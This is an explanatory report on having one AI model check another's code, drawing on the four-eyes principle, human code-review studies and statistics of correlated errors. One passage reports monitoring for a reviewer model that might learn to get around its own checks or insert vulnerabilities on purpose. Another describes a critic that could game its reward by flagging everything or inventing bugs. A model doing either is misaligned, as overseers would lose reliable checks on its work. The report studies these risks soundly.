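# Using one AI model to check another's work: the four-eyes principle and the evidence for it

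## What it means to check one model with another, and where the four-eyes rule comes from

Checking one AI model with another means having a second model look for problems in the first model's work before anyone relies on it. Most public examples come from programming, where language models now write a lot of code and programmers have long reviewed each other's work.

A case from May 2026 shows the basic arrangement. Jarred Sumner, who created Bun (a program that runs JavaScript outside the browser), had Anthropic's Claude translate it from the programming language Zig into Rust. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes a bug in a few lines that close a communication channel to another process. The lines, written by one Claude, passed the channel to an outside library, libuv, for closing. libuv keeps the memory address until its next round of work, then runs a cleanup function that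 frees the memory. But Rust frees the same memory as soon as the surrounding block of code ends. libuv would therefore have kept pointing at memory that had already been freed, and then freed it again. The code compiled and looked plausible. A second Claude, which was given only the diff (the list of changed lines) and told to assume that the code was wrong, reported both faults, and the repair took one line.

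Sumner, who chose this bug as a showcase, works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. The example shows that a checker can find a real and fairly subtle error, but not how often that happens. According to Anthropic's own guide to such migrations, nineteen faults surfaced after the merge, even though two Claude reviewers had read every line of the initial translation and the whole existing test suite had passed.

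In this report, the *generator* is the model that produces the work, and a *checker* is any model that judges another model's work. A *critic* is a checker that writes out the faults it finds, and a *reviewer* is a checker, human or AI, that examines a proposed code change. One model can fill several of these roles. For example, the prompt in OpenAI's *Build Code Review with the Codex SDK* turns a general coding model into a reviewer by telling it that the change was "made by another engineer".

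### Complaining, deciding, rewriting

A checker can have quite different jobs, and a good result in one of them doesn't carry over to the others.

The most limited job for a checking model is to point out problems. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, built an early critic of this kind at OpenAI, called CriticGPT. It reads a question and an answer and writes comments, each attached to a quoted passage of the answer. In their example, a user wants a function that opens files only inside the directory "/safedir". ChatGPT's solution tested whether the file's path started with those characters, which would also let through files in a directory called "/safedir_old". CriticGPT pointed this out and suggested a sounder test. Anthropic's commercial reviewer also only comments on code, and leaves the approval of changes to people. Anthropic's *Bringing Code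 Review to Claude Code* describes a one-line change that looked routine but would have broken authentication for a live service. The reviewer flagged it as critical, and the engineers fixed it before merging. A wrong comment takes up someone's time but does not change the code.

A checker can also accept or reject work. Its verdict or score then automatically determines whether the work moves forward or goes back, or whether a model in training gets a reward. If the checker is wrong, it may let a fault through marked as approved or hold up good work.

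The checker can also rewrite the work. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave a reviewing model a programming problem and another model's draft, and forbade it to run anything. The model had to return the draft if it was correct and a corrected version if not. A human reviewer first decides whether to accept the change, edit it lightly or reject it, but this set-up skips that step because the model must output a program every time. A mistake in assessing the draft can therefore go straight into the code and cause a *regression*, in which the review makes correct work wrong. Xiang and colleagues see this as a limitation of their design and suggest first asking the reviewer whether to intervene at all.

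In the Bun project, Sumner separated the roles so that the implementer did not review, the reviewers did not write code, and, during the trial run, a separate "fixer" applied the reviewers' suggestions. Under Anthropic's guide, a third agent decides when two reviewers disagree.

### The rule in banks and public offices

The four-eyes principle (in German *Vier-Augen-Prinzip*) requires a second person to examine an action before it takes effect. Open Risk Manual's *Four Eyes Principle*, an entry in an online handbook of risk management, adds that this person must be "independent and competent". In the everyday version, which banks call maker-checker, one employee enters a payment and another approves it.

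Germany wrote a form of the rule into its Banking Act in 1976, after the collapse of the Herstatt bank. A bank then needed at least two managing directors to get a licence. For very large loans, a Bundestag paper amending the Act presupposes a unanimous decision by all managing directors, not just two. If a bank made such a loan without that vote, it had one month to tell the supervisors whether the directors had since voted and what they had decided. The law therefore provided for a check after the fact, which the strict version of the principle rules out.

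Outside Germany, supervisors use "four-eyes" for several related controls. The Central Bank of the UAE's *Internal Control Framework* applies the term to segregation of duties, cross-checking, dual control of assets (neither of two people can access them alone) and double signatures. The Basle Committee on Banking Supervision's *The Basle Committee Issues a Framework for Internal Control Systems* (1998) also includes segregation of duties among the thirteen principles it announced for banks. *Segregation of Functions* (2019), from the Saudi central bank (SAMA), bars bank branches from giving any one person unrestricted authority to initiate a transaction, commit the branch to it, pay the money and enter it in the accounts.

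In public administration, the four-eyes rule appears among the measures against bribery. *Verhütung und Bekämpfung von Korruption in der öffentlichen Verwaltung* (2005), an anti-corruption circular from the interior ministry of North Rhine-Westphalia, lists the Vier-Augen-Prinzip (four-eyes principle) in its chapter on public contracts. At the federal level, *Empfehlungen zur Korruptionsprävention in der Bundesverwaltung* (2012) uses the term "Mehr-Augen-Prinzip" (more-eyes principle) and pairs it with transparency.

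### A second person for every pull request

Software teams apply the rule through the *pull request*, a proposed change to a codebase that colleagues can review and discuss before someone merges it into the main version. On GitHub, the largest site for hosting code, a reviewer can comment, approve the change, or ask for improvements before it is merged. According to GitHub's *Approving a pull request with required reviews*, if a project requires reviews, nobody can merge a pull request until a set number of people with write or admin permissions have approved it.

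Review by a second person is an optional setting. Microsoft's *Add a rule to require a review*, a training exercise, shows beginners how to turn it on. They tick one box to require a pull request and another to require approvals, then leave the number of approvals at 1. Until November 2021, a project could not require pull requests without also requiring approvals. GitHub's *Require pull requests without requiring reviews* (2021) announced that it now could, for instance to keep a record of changes or to run automated tests on them. A project that works entirely with pull requests may therefore have no second reader.

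Even with the box ticked, the software enforces less than the bankers' definition requires. It can verify that the approver has the right permissions, but not that the approver is competent or has read the code. There is a separate empirical literature on how much conscientious human readers catch.

### Two aims, two kinds of independence

The Open Risk Manual says the rule should reduce two main risks: mistakes and oversights in ordinary business, and fraud by insiders. Banks cite both. Kayhan (2024), a fraud-risk manager at Citi, begins the case for dual approval by observing that everyone eventually makes a mistake, however clever or well trained. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Required Absences from Sensitive Positions* focuses on abuse. It says fraud is easier where a bank doesn't divide and rotate duties, but warns against relying on any single control.

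The two aims call for different things from the second person. In the days of punched cards, one operator typed in the data, a second typed the same data again, and a machine compared the keystrokes. The check worked as long as the two didn't hit the same wrong key in the same place. Launching a Minuteman nuclear missile takes two officers. Each can open only one of the two locks on the safe, and each turns one of two keys that are too far apart for one person to reach both. Neither officer has to know anything the other doesn't, as long as neither can act alone.

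Two checkers can easily have one kind of independence without the other. Two honest bookkeepers who learned the same wrong tax rule from the same teacher protect a firm against embezzlement but won't catch the tax error. A bookkeeper and a better-trained accomplice would get the taxes right but steal from the firm together.

The more familiar problem with AI checkers is that they may make the same errors as the author, which reduces the value of a second opinion. Martin Bens, a developer writing in Shopware's *An experiment in working with multiple AI models*, ran every review in a fresh session because a reviewer that shares the author's context tends to miss what the author missed. Sumner's reviewers likewise saw the diff but none of the reasoning behind it. This removes one source of shared error, but two copies of a model have the same training and may still misread the same line in the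 same way. Checks are therefore divided into *self-checks* (by the same model), *same-family checks* (by a related model from the same series) and *cross-family checks* (by a model from a different series). Kling (2026), who used Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex to translate part of the Ladybird browser into Rust, asked different models to look for mistakes in the result.

Protection against abuse is harder to carry over to models. If one person launches both the generator and the checker and writes the instructions for both, as Sumner and Bens did, the pair offers no protection against that person. The model itself could also be the insider. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe OpenAI's Codex reviewer and name the risk that AI-written code introduces vulnerabilities "accidentally or intentionally". Their generator and reviewer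 are the same underlying model with different tasks, so they watch for signs that it is learning to get around its own checks. They acknowledge that no clean direct measurement of this exists, so they compare how often the reviewer finds real problems in AI-written and human-written changes. Using the same model as reviewer seems an odd way to guard against intentional vulnerabilities, but it can still catch many accidental bugs.

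### Recall, precision and false alarms

Suppose a team receives 1,000 code changes, of which 100 are faulty. A checker flags 70 of the faulty ones and 45 of the 900 good ones.

*Recall* is the share of real errors that the checker finds, here 70 of 100, or 70%. A *false alarm* is a flag on something that is not an error. There are 45 of these, which is 5% of the good changes. *Precision* is the share of flags that are right, here 70 of 115, or 61%. If the team accepts every unflagged change, 30 of the 885 accepted changes are faulty, or 3.4%, compared with 10% without the checker.

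Accuracy alone would hide most of this. The checker judges 925 of the 1,000 changes correctly, but a checker that approved everything would get 900 right.

Now let the generator improve, so that only 10 changes in 1,000 are faulty, and leave the checker exactly as it was.

| | 100 faulty changes | 10 faulty changes |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty changes flagged | 70 | 7 |
| Good changes flagged | 45 | about 50 |
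| Precision | 61% | 12% |
| Faulty changes accepted | 30 | 3 |
| Faulty share of accepted changes | 3.4% | 0.3% |

Recall is still 70%, but seven flags in eight are now wrong. With *b* for the share of changes that are faulty, *r* for recall and *f* for the share of good changes that draw a false alarm, the relation is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\,b}{r\,b + f\,(1-b)}$$

To get back to 61% precision at the same recall, the checker would have to cut its false alarm rate on good changes from 5% to about 0.45%. A precision figure therefore means little unless the reader knows how many errors there were to find.

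Whether 12% precision is tolerable depends on how much work a flag saves or creates. Trębacz and colleagues calculate the value of a finding as the chance that it is right times what it saves, minus the effort of human verification, minus the chance that it is wrong times the damage of a false alarm. In an invented example, a correct flag saves an hour, verifying any flag takes ten minutes, and a false alarm does harm equivalent to losing another fifteen minutes. Each flag then saves about 21 minutes on average at 61% precision, but loses about 16 at 12%. OpenAI accepted somewhat lower recall in its deployed reviewer for a similar reason, since developers stop using a tool that raises mostly false alarms.

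Recall is harder to measure than precision. You can judge a checker's complaints one by one, but to count what it missed you need a list of everything there was to find. McAleese and colleagues got such a list by paying contractors to insert bugs into code, then checked whether a critique caught the inserted bug. (This is stricter than the example above, where a flag on a faulty change counts as right even if the complaint is about the wrong line.) Bens took seven defects from earlier reviews, restored the code to its state before they were fixed, and hid the answers from the reviewing models. Two of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models each found three of the seven (43% recall), though not the same three, and the smallest found one (14%). The code had already been through four rounds of review, and most conditions were run only once. One defect was found in just one of six identical runs, so you can't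 tell much from a single review about what the same model would find on another try.

### Reinforcement learning in brief

Developers can also train a model to be a better checker, often through *reinforcement learning*. The model produces several outputs for the same task, something scores them, and the training procedure repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. This requires a way to score the outputs, but nobody has to show the model a correct answer. The scores may come from people or from *execution feedback*, the results of running the code or its tests. Human rating is slow and expensive, so developers often train a separate model, called a reward model, to predict people's ratings. For CriticGPT, contractors rated several critiques of each answer, and developers trained a reward model to predict those ratings, then used the reward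 model's scores to train CriticGPT.

A checker can also help train a generator by scoring its output. Trębacz and colleagues want a checker used this way to catch as many mistakes as possible, even if it raises false alarms, whereas they would rather have the reviewer that developers see miss some mistakes than raise false alarms.

The choice of score matters because training pushes a critic towards whatever earns points. If a critic got points only for finding bugs, it could get the maximum score by flagging all 1,000 changes in the example, with 100% recall but 10% precision. McAleese and colleagues found a milder form of this problem. Longer critiques tended to cover more of the real faults but were also more likely to contain nitpicks and invented bugs.

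## Human code review: what a second reader catches

### Why the author is not enough

A programmer who wants to admit everyone aged 18 and over may type `age > 18`, which excludes 18-year-olds. The author knows what the line is supposed to do and can easily misread it as "18 and over" when checking it. A colleague reading the line for the first time is more likely to notice what it says. Anyone who submits code for review also already believes it is ready. For these reasons, McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues (2014), in *The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation*, treat a change approved only by its own author as essentially unreviewed.

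Review also saves money if it catches faults early. Michael Fagan of IBM, who turned code review into a formal procedure, estimated that fixing an error early in development costs 10 to 100 times less than fixing it in the last half of the process. *Improving Quality Through Software Inspections*, a guide for programmers, repeats figures from a large German company, where a defect found in testing cost 14.5 times as much to correct as one found by inspection, and a defect found by a customer cost 68 times as much. But these ratios compare different bugs. A bug that survives until a customer hits it is probably harder to track down than the average bug found by inspection, and might have cost more to fix at any stage. Fixing bugs early is still cheaper, but the ratios probably exaggerate how much you save by finding a given bug sooner.

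The third reason, unrelated to errors, is that at least two people have seen the code after a review, so the team is less stuck if the author leaves.

### Fagan's inspections at IBM

The procedure in Fagan's *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (1976) was much more elaborate than a pull request review. A typical team had four people: the designer, the coder, a tester and a moderator, preferably from an unrelated project. They first studied the material alone, along with lists of the errors found most often in recent inspections. Then they met for no more than two hours at a time. In a design inspection, the coder usually talked through the designer's work, covering every branch of the logic, while the others asked questions. The meeting was only for finding errors, so the moderator noted each one and moved on, and the author made the repairs afterwards. If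 the repairs changed more than 5% of the material, the team inspected all of it again.

Fagan tried this on part of an operating system, which three programmers designed and 13 coded. Coding productivity was 23% higher than without inspections, even after counting the time the inspections took. Later testing also found 38% fewer errors per thousand lines than in a sample reviewed in walk-throughs, which are looser meetings run by the author of the work. The design inspection saved 94 programmer-hours per thousand lines and the code inspection saved 51, but a third inspection, after the first round of testing, took 20 hours more than it saved.

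At the insurer Aetna, inspections of a smaller business program found 38 errors per thousand statements. Testing found another eight, and none turned up in the first six months of use. Inspections therefore caught 82% of the known errors, which is very good recall, but the figure leaves out any errors still unnoticed after those six months. In one case at IBM, inspections found about two thirds of the errors reported during development.

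Fagan was reporting on his own method, and he warned that his results depended on many factors and did not represent every situation. Later studies, summarised in an article in Communications of the ACM, found that other ways of inspecting code caught more errors than Fagan's, and that the meetings slowed projects by an average of two weeks. An inspection of systems software took four people 90 to 100 hours in total. Most teams have since moved to a lighter process in which one or two colleagues read a change on their own screens and type comments.

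### Most comments are not about bugs

Counts of "defects" combine very different kinds of problems. Mäntylä and Lassenius (2009), in *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?*, examined 388 findings from nine review meetings at a company that makes engineering software, and 371 from 23 student reviews. They counted as a defect anything the review team agreed fell short of good quality. After they removed false alarms, 77% of the company's defects and 85% of the students' were *evolvability defects*, such as misleading names, missing comments, and duplicated or misplaced code. These make a program harder to understand or change but don't affect what it does. The rest, less than a quarter in each group, could make the program fail.

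The programmers had already tested their code before the reviews, so the easiest functional bugs were probably gone. The split therefore reflects what was left to find and what reviewers noticed, not how good reviewers are at finding bugs. Tests can't detect evolvability defects, which can slow later work. Mäntylä and Lassenius cite an experiment with two programs that did the same thing, in which adding features to the less evolvable one took 28% longer and fixing errors took 36% longer.

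The split between maintainability and functional changes seems fairly stable. *Modern Code Reviews in Open-source Projects* classified more than 1,400 changes to reviewed code in two projects and again found that roughly 75% concerned maintainability and 25% function. In an earlier study by Siy and Votta, which Mäntylä and Lassenius set out to test, 60% of findings concerned evolvability, 18% were functional defects and 22% were false alarms. Those reviewers had a precision of 78% if evolvability problems such as confusing names count as errors, and 18% if only bugs count. Anyone comparing human and AI reviewers also has to decide whether to count evolvability problems.

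Bacchelli and Bird watched 17 Microsoft developers review code, and surveyed 165 managers and 873 programmers, for *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review* (2013). Finding defects was the top reason for review among 44% of the programmers, just ahead of improving the code (39%). But when Bacchelli and Bird sorted 570 review comments, only 78 (14%) were about defects, while 165 (29%) proposed improvements to working code. Of the comments about defects, 65 concerned slips in logic, such as a wrong condition, and only five concerned security.

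Comment counts are a crude measure of value, since one comment that prevents data loss can matter more than fifty about variable names. But the interviews suggest the same conclusion as the counts. One senior developer had seen quite a few reviews in which someone commented on the formatting and missed a security problem.

Bacchelli and Bird argue that reviewers often miss deeper problems because they don't understand the change well enough. In the survey, 91% of programmers said that unfamiliar files take longer to review, and 82% said that reviewers who know the files give different feedback, mainly in that it is more detailed and more likely to catch subtle defects. Reviewers often walked over to the author to ask what a change was for. An outsider doesn't share the author's assumptions, but may not know enough to see that one of them is wrong. The most useful human reviewer is probably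 someone who knows the surrounding code well but did not write the change.

According to one of Google's first employees, the company introduced code review mainly to make developers write code that others could understand, rather than to find bugs (Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues, *Modern Code Review*, 2018). The practice has become very light. In the logs of nine million changes, the median change had 24 modified lines and one reviewer, and most changes drew no comment beyond the approval. Developers spent about three hours a week reviewing.

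Sadowski and colleagues also asked engineers about a change they had recently submitted. Of the 44 who answered, two said that the comments had found a bug, yet all 44 agreed that code review at Google is valuable. We can infer very little about recall from this result, because recall depends on how many of the changes had bugs. If only three did, catching two would be excellent. The engineers may also value review for what they learn from it. Those in their first year got more than twice as many comments per change as longer-serving colleagues, and engineers see many more files than they edit. The study leaves the question of how much they learn by reviewing those files to future work.

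### Does reviewed code break less often?

McIntosh and colleagues studied whether code review affects the number of bugs in released software. They examined four releases of open-source software: two of Qt, a toolkit for building applications, and one each of VTK and ITK, which process images. For each component (a folder of code), they calculated the share of changes that someone had reviewed and counted the bugs that developers fixed in the six months after release. Their statistical model accounted for other predictors of bugs, such as the component's size, its earlier bugs and its number of occasional contributors.

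More review was associated with fewer bugs, but review coverage contributed significantly to the model in only two of the four releases. The abstract reports "up to two" additional bugs for components with low coverage and up to five for those with low participation. These are worst-case numbers. The model's predictions are rounded up, so a predicted 0.1 bugs becomes one.

The raw counts in the paper make it possible to compare components where every change had a review with all the others:

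| Release | Fully reviewed components with bugs | Other components with bugs |
|---|---|---|
| Qt 5.0.0 | 222 of 1,201 (18%) | 32 of 138 (23%) |
| Qt 5.1.0 | 131 of 1,175 (11%) | 56 of 162 (35%) |
| VTK 5.10.0 | 1 of 8 (13%) | 14 of 162 (9%) |
| ITK 4.3.0 | 20 of 125 (16%) | 4 of 93 (4%) |

The fully reviewed components had significantly fewer bugs only in Qt 5.1.0. In ITK they look much worse, but review probably didn't cause the bugs. Only eight of ITK's 352 changes lacked a review, so most of the 93 components that weren't fully reviewed had probably not changed, and unchanged code rarely acquires new bugs.

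What reviewers did seemed to matter more than whether a review took place. Among fully reviewed components, those with more undiscussed changes had more bugs in all three releases with enough data (both Qt releases and ITK). Self-approval made a significant difference in one Qt release, and approving changes faster than 200 lines an hour did in the other. A follow-up, *An Empirical Study of the Impact of Modern Code Review Practices* (McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues, 2015), also found a significant link between reviewers' expertise and software quality.

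This evidence doesn't establish how many bugs review prevents. Teams may give risky code more review, which would make review look useless or even harmful. Or careful teams may both review and test more, which would make review look better than it is. The effect of review is also hard to isolate in Qt's serial port code, which had many bugs and nine components in which at most 10% of changes were reviewed. Developers had built much of it in an experimental area with lax rules, before Qt adopted its review tool, so the bugs may have come from the missing reviews, the experimental code, or both. Researchers can correct statistically for code size or past bugs, but they have no measure of how risky a change looked to the team at the time.

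A better test would randomly assign similar code changes to more or less review and follow them for months. Few companies would want to run that test on their own product. Testing AI checkers is much easier, because researchers can give the same faulty program to several models, or to the same model many times.

### When a machine wrote the code

Most of these studies predate AI-written pull requests. People may be accepting such code without checking it, and early figures seem to support this. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests that coding agents (AI systems that carry out programming tasks on their own) had opened on GitHub, and found no review for 61% of them.

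But many of those projects may review very little code, whoever wrote it. In projects with both kinds of pull request, 29% of the agent-written ones and 35% of the human-written ones had no review. By the paper's counts, a human took part in reviewing 30% of the agent-written pull requests and 31% of the human-written ones. The content of people's comments differed more. About 26% of human comments on the agents' work were instructions to an AI tool, for example to fix a formatting failure, compared with under 2% on human work. The study doesn't show how carefully people read the code, because it puts "thanks" in the same category as detailed criticism.

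*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) followed projects over time and found that in mid-2025, more than half of the agent-written pull requests they merged had no human review. By early 2026, the share was close to 14%, about the same as for human-written pull requests. However, in 40.1% of agent-written pull requests, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had assigned the agent the work. The corresponding figure for human-written code was 21.5%.

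A developer who gives a coding agent a task didn't write the resulting code, so they can read it fairly fresh. But they chose the task, may have told the agent how to do it, and probably want the result merged. Agarwal and colleagues found that, in the same data, agent-written code gets either more or less independent review than human-written code, depending on whether this developer counts as a second pair of eyes.

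In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 practitioners as they reviewed four short Python files. Humans had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as AI-generated and varied which ones. People looked longer at the same code when it had the label. They spent about 15 seconds longer on one complex 25-line passage, an increase of 60%. Many participants said they read the labelled code more thoroughly, but the researchers concluded that they did not, because their eyes moved across the text in jumps of the same length. The files contained planted faults, but the study did not measure how many of these people found, so it remains unclear whether the extra time helped.

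Human reviewers also seem to go through more rounds of discussion over AI-written code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which they went through 11.8% more rounds than with human-written code. The AI-written code could have been worse, or the reviewers could have been stricter with it.

### The checks around the reviewer

Software teams can tolerate reviewers who miss a lot because review is rarely the only check. Automated tests usually run first. In Gerrit, the review tool that Qt used, a program can build and test each proposed change and post the result next to the human reviewers' scores. A project can require approval from both the program and the reviewers. Google runs the related tests before a change enters the codebase, and if one fails, the developer must explicitly override it to go ahead.

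*Static analysis* looks for known patterns of error without running the code. At the time of Sadowski and colleagues' study, Google had 110 such analysers, whose warnings appeared beside the human comments. Developers could mark a warning as "Not useful", and Google repaired or switched off analysers that got too many of these marks. Google used this feedback to handle false alarms, which are also a problem with AI reviewers.

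Tools could take over more of the reviewer's work. Gunawardena, Tempero and Blincoe (2022), in *Concerns identified in code review*, classified the defects that reviewers raise in practice. *What are code reviews really good for?*, a blog post about this research, quotes an estimate that tools could accurately detect 38% of them. A human or AI reviewer is most useful for finding the rest, such as code that works but solves the wrong problem.

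More checks follow the merge. *Who Approved This?* (2026) reports that some large organisations test changes only after submission because checking every change beforehand takes too many resources. Many companies also use a *staged release*, in which they first give a new version to a small share of users, watch for crashes and other failures, and withdraw it if necessary.

With invented numbers, suppose that 100 of 1,000 changes are faulty and that tests stop 60 of them. The reviewer catches 10 of the other 40, which is a recall of only 25%. If the staged release then exposes 20 of the remaining 30, only 10 faults reach all users. A team without tests or a staged release would get a much worse result from the same reviewer. (In practice the reviewer would then also see the 60 easier faults, and would probably catch some of them.)

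Tests and staged releases catch some faults less reliably than others. If the author misunderstood what the customer wanted and also wrote the tests, the tests will check for the wrong behavior. A staged release exposes crashes well, but a security hole can stay open for years without causing a visible failure. The reviewer may be the only real check on faults like these before they do damage.

### What a pair of models can copy

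Fresh reading is easy to arrange with AI. You can start a new session and give the reviewing model only the changed lines, as Sumner did in the Bun project. Human teams can't do this as cleanly, since a colleague who sat through the planning meeting can't forget it. But the Microsoft study suggests that reviewers find little in a change whose purpose they don't understand. A sensible compromise might be to show the reviewing model what the author was asked to do, but not how the author reasoned about it. Some of Khojah and colleagues' participants worked this way, treating the prompt shown above the code as the requirement and checking the code against it line by line.

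Separate roles are just as easy to copy. A developer can prompt one model to find errors and leave the repairs to another, as Fagan did with his inspection teams. The prompt can also include Fagan's lists of frequent errors, updated from the project's history.

Two human colleagues have usually had different teachers and jobs and worked on different bugs, whereas two sessions of one model share all their training. A model from another company may differ more, but how much more is an empirical question. If one model writes a change and another approves it, the team may also lose the human benefits of review and end up with code that none of its members has read.

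A second model also doesn't bring accountability. If a colleague approves a change that breaks the product, others can ask why, and the colleague will probably read the next one more carefully. This doesn't require punishment, and Fagan insisted that managers keep inspection results out of performance appraisals. A reviewing model can't be held responsible, and it may approve the same mistake again tomorrow unless someone changes its instructions or training. Responsibility stays with the people who set up the models or merge the code. Even *The End of Code Review* (2026), which proposes replacing human approval with an automated sign-off, mentions cases where a named person must be legally accountable.

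## Theory: when a second checker lowers the error rate

The case for having one model check another usually rests on two assumptions, both partly true. The first is that finding a fault is easier than producing faultless work, so even a checker no better than the generator can catch its mistakes. The second is that the checker and the generator make mistakes on different items. If only the first assumption fails, the checker can still redo the whole task and compare answers, though this takes about as much work as the original task. If the second fails, the checker makes the same mistakes as the generator and so approves them.

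### Finding one fault and avoiding all of them

A program is correct only if it gives the right result on every input it might receive, so one wrong result shows that it is incorrect. The author has to find a correct program among a huge number of possible ones, while a critic needs to find only one input on which the program fails. Anyone who knows the right answer for that input can confirm the error by running the program on it.

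Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, had 27 students write the same program and described some of the bugs. One was in this line, which passes the coordinates of three points to a function:

`sam3pts(x[i], y[i], x[j], y[i], x[k], y[k])`

The second `y[i]` should be `y[j]`. A reader can spot that without being able to write the several hundred lines around it.

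The critic has to search too, though. This bug made the program fail on only 1,297 of a million random inputs, so 200 random tests would miss it about 77% of the time. Reading the line probably works better, because the pattern of letters looks wrong. How much less computation checking takes than writing has to be measured, and OpenAI has studied this by giving its reviewer only limited computation.

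Checking is also harder when the error is an omission. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the 180-degree case. The code they did write may all be correct, so to notice the gap a checker has to work out the full list of cases, which is a large part of writing the program. A critic like CriticGPT, which attaches each comment to a quoted passage, also has no obvious passage to quote for an omission.

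A check that finds no errors is much weaker evidence of correctness than a proof. All 27 programs passed 200 random tests, but 21 of them later failed at least once in a million tests. The worst failed on almost 1% of inputs, and a program that bad still has about a 14% chance of passing 200 tests. As a rule of thumb, *n* random tests without a failure show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*, which is 1.5% for 200 tests. Critical systems in airliners are supposed to fail no more than once in a billion hours. Showing this by testing would take about three billion hours without a failure, or more than 340,000 years. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (Butler and Finelli) concludes that statistical testing can't establish reliability at this level. When an AI reviewer reports no errors, the result is even harder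 to interpret, because it means little unless you know the reviewer's recall, the share of errors it catches.

Even a proof only shows that the program does what the specification requires, and the specification may be ambiguous. For *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave Knight and Leveson's specification to AI coding agents and found that it is unclear about whether to measure certain angles from 0 to 180 degrees or from 0 to 360. The choice makes no difference in exact arithmetic, but the programs had to compare numbers with limited precision, and the two readings gave different answers in borderline cases. The study counted one reading as wrong because the reference program used the other. A checker without that reference program could only report the ambiguity, which would still be useful.

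Knight and Leveson had seen a similar fault in 1986, when four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles. They blamed it on the students' grasp of numerical analysis and thought the specification was fine. So people can disagree about whether a program is wrong or its specification is unclear, even when they can read both.

### How often both models are wrong

The second assumption is easier to quantify. One way is to ask two models about the same set of false claims, for example that certain faulty functions are correct. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) defines *false agreement* as the case where both models accept the same false claim, which leaves nothing to alert the user.

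Let $E_1$ be 1 if the first model accepts a false claim and 0 if it rejects it, and define $E_2$ in the same way for the second model. The average of $E_1$ is the first model's error rate on these claims, $p_1$, and the average of $E_2$ is $p_2$. The product $E_1E_2$ is 1 only when both models accept the claim, so its average is the rate of false agreement, FA. The covariance of two variables is the average of their product minus the product of their averages:

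$$\text{Cov}(E_1,E_2) = FA - p_1p_2$$

The correlation ρ is the covariance divided by both standard deviations. Squaring a variable that is always 0 or 1 doesn't change it, so its variance is $p - p^2$ and its standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. This gives

$$\rho = \frac{FA - p_1p_2}{\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}\,\sqrt{p_2(1-p_2)}}$$

and, after rearranging,

$$FA = p_1p_2 + \rho\,\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}\,\sqrt{p_2(1-p_2)}$$

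The first term is the overlap that chance alone would produce. The second is the extra overlap from correlated errors.

If both models accept 10% of the false claims, each standard deviation is 0.3, and the formula becomes 0.01 + 0.09ρ.

| Error correlation ρ | Both models wrong | Share of the first model's errors that the second exposes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 90% |
| 0.3 | 3.7% | 63% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% |

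The second model has the same error rate in every row. A correlation of 0.3 between the two models' errors makes false agreement almost four times as common as it would be if the errors were independent.

The formula holds for any two models that judge the same fixed claims. In a real review, the checker usually sees the generator's answer, perhaps with a persuasive explanation. Gorbett and colleagues think errors may be more correlated in that case, so using a correlation measured on fixed claims may overestimate the benefit of a second checker.

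### A better checker or a more different one?

Two models can't both be wrong more often than the more accurate one is wrong, so false agreement is at most min(p₁, p₂). With error rates of 10% and 5%, it is 0.5% if the errors are independent and 5% if the worse model also makes every error the better one makes. (In the second case ρ is only about 0.69, because two binary variables with different averages can't be perfectly correlated.) False agreement can therefore differ tenfold for the same two error rates.

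The bound also shows that a checker's accuracy can matter more than how much it differs from the generator. Suppose the generator accepts 10% of false claims. A checker that accepts only 1% limits false agreement to at most 1%, even if the generator shares every one of its errors. A completely independent checker exceeds that 1% if it accepts more than 10% of false claims.

In less extreme cases, you have to calculate the combined effect of accuracy and correlation. A checker with a 5% error rate and a correlation of 0.3 with the generator leaves about 2.5% false agreement. A checker with a 20% error rate and a correlation of only 0.1 leaves 3.2%, so the first checker is better despite its higher correlation. The second would need a correlation below about 0.04 to match it. But a checker with a 10% error rate and a correlation of 0.1 leaves 1.9%, which is better than both. When two checkers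 are equally accurate, the less correlated one is always better.

Gorbett and colleagues found that pairing models from different families lowered the correlation of their errors but barely changed false agreement. Someone who picks a checker only because another company made it may be improving the less important of these two measures.

False agreement covers only false claims, so a fair comparison between checkers also has to count their false alarms.

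### Knight and Leveson's 27 programs

Software engineers argued about shared errors long before AI checkers existed. In *N-version programming*, several teams write the same program from one specification, the versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority answer. If each version fails on one input in a thousand and the failures are independent, two given versions fail together on one input in a million. Some proponents hoped to save on testing this way, and one suggestion was to buy the versions by mail order from hobbyists. The Airbus A310 already used two separately written programs to control its slats and flaps.

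Knight and Leveson tested whether the failures were independent. Nine advanced students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program that reads simulated radar data, checks 15 mostly geometric conditions and decides whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the project with each other, and answered questions by email to avoid giving accidental hints. To enter the experiment, each program had to pass 200 random tests. Every program got a different set, because a common set might have removed the shared faults they were looking for.

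All 27 programs then ran on the same million random inputs. Each run produced 241 yes-or-no results, and a program failed on an input if it crashed or if any result differed from that of a 28th program, which had been through several million tests. Six of the students' programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs.

In Knight and Leveson's experiment, two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that independent failures would be expected to coincide on about 127. The difference is about 100 standard deviations, and Knight and Leveson needed only 2.33 to reject independence at the 99% level. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

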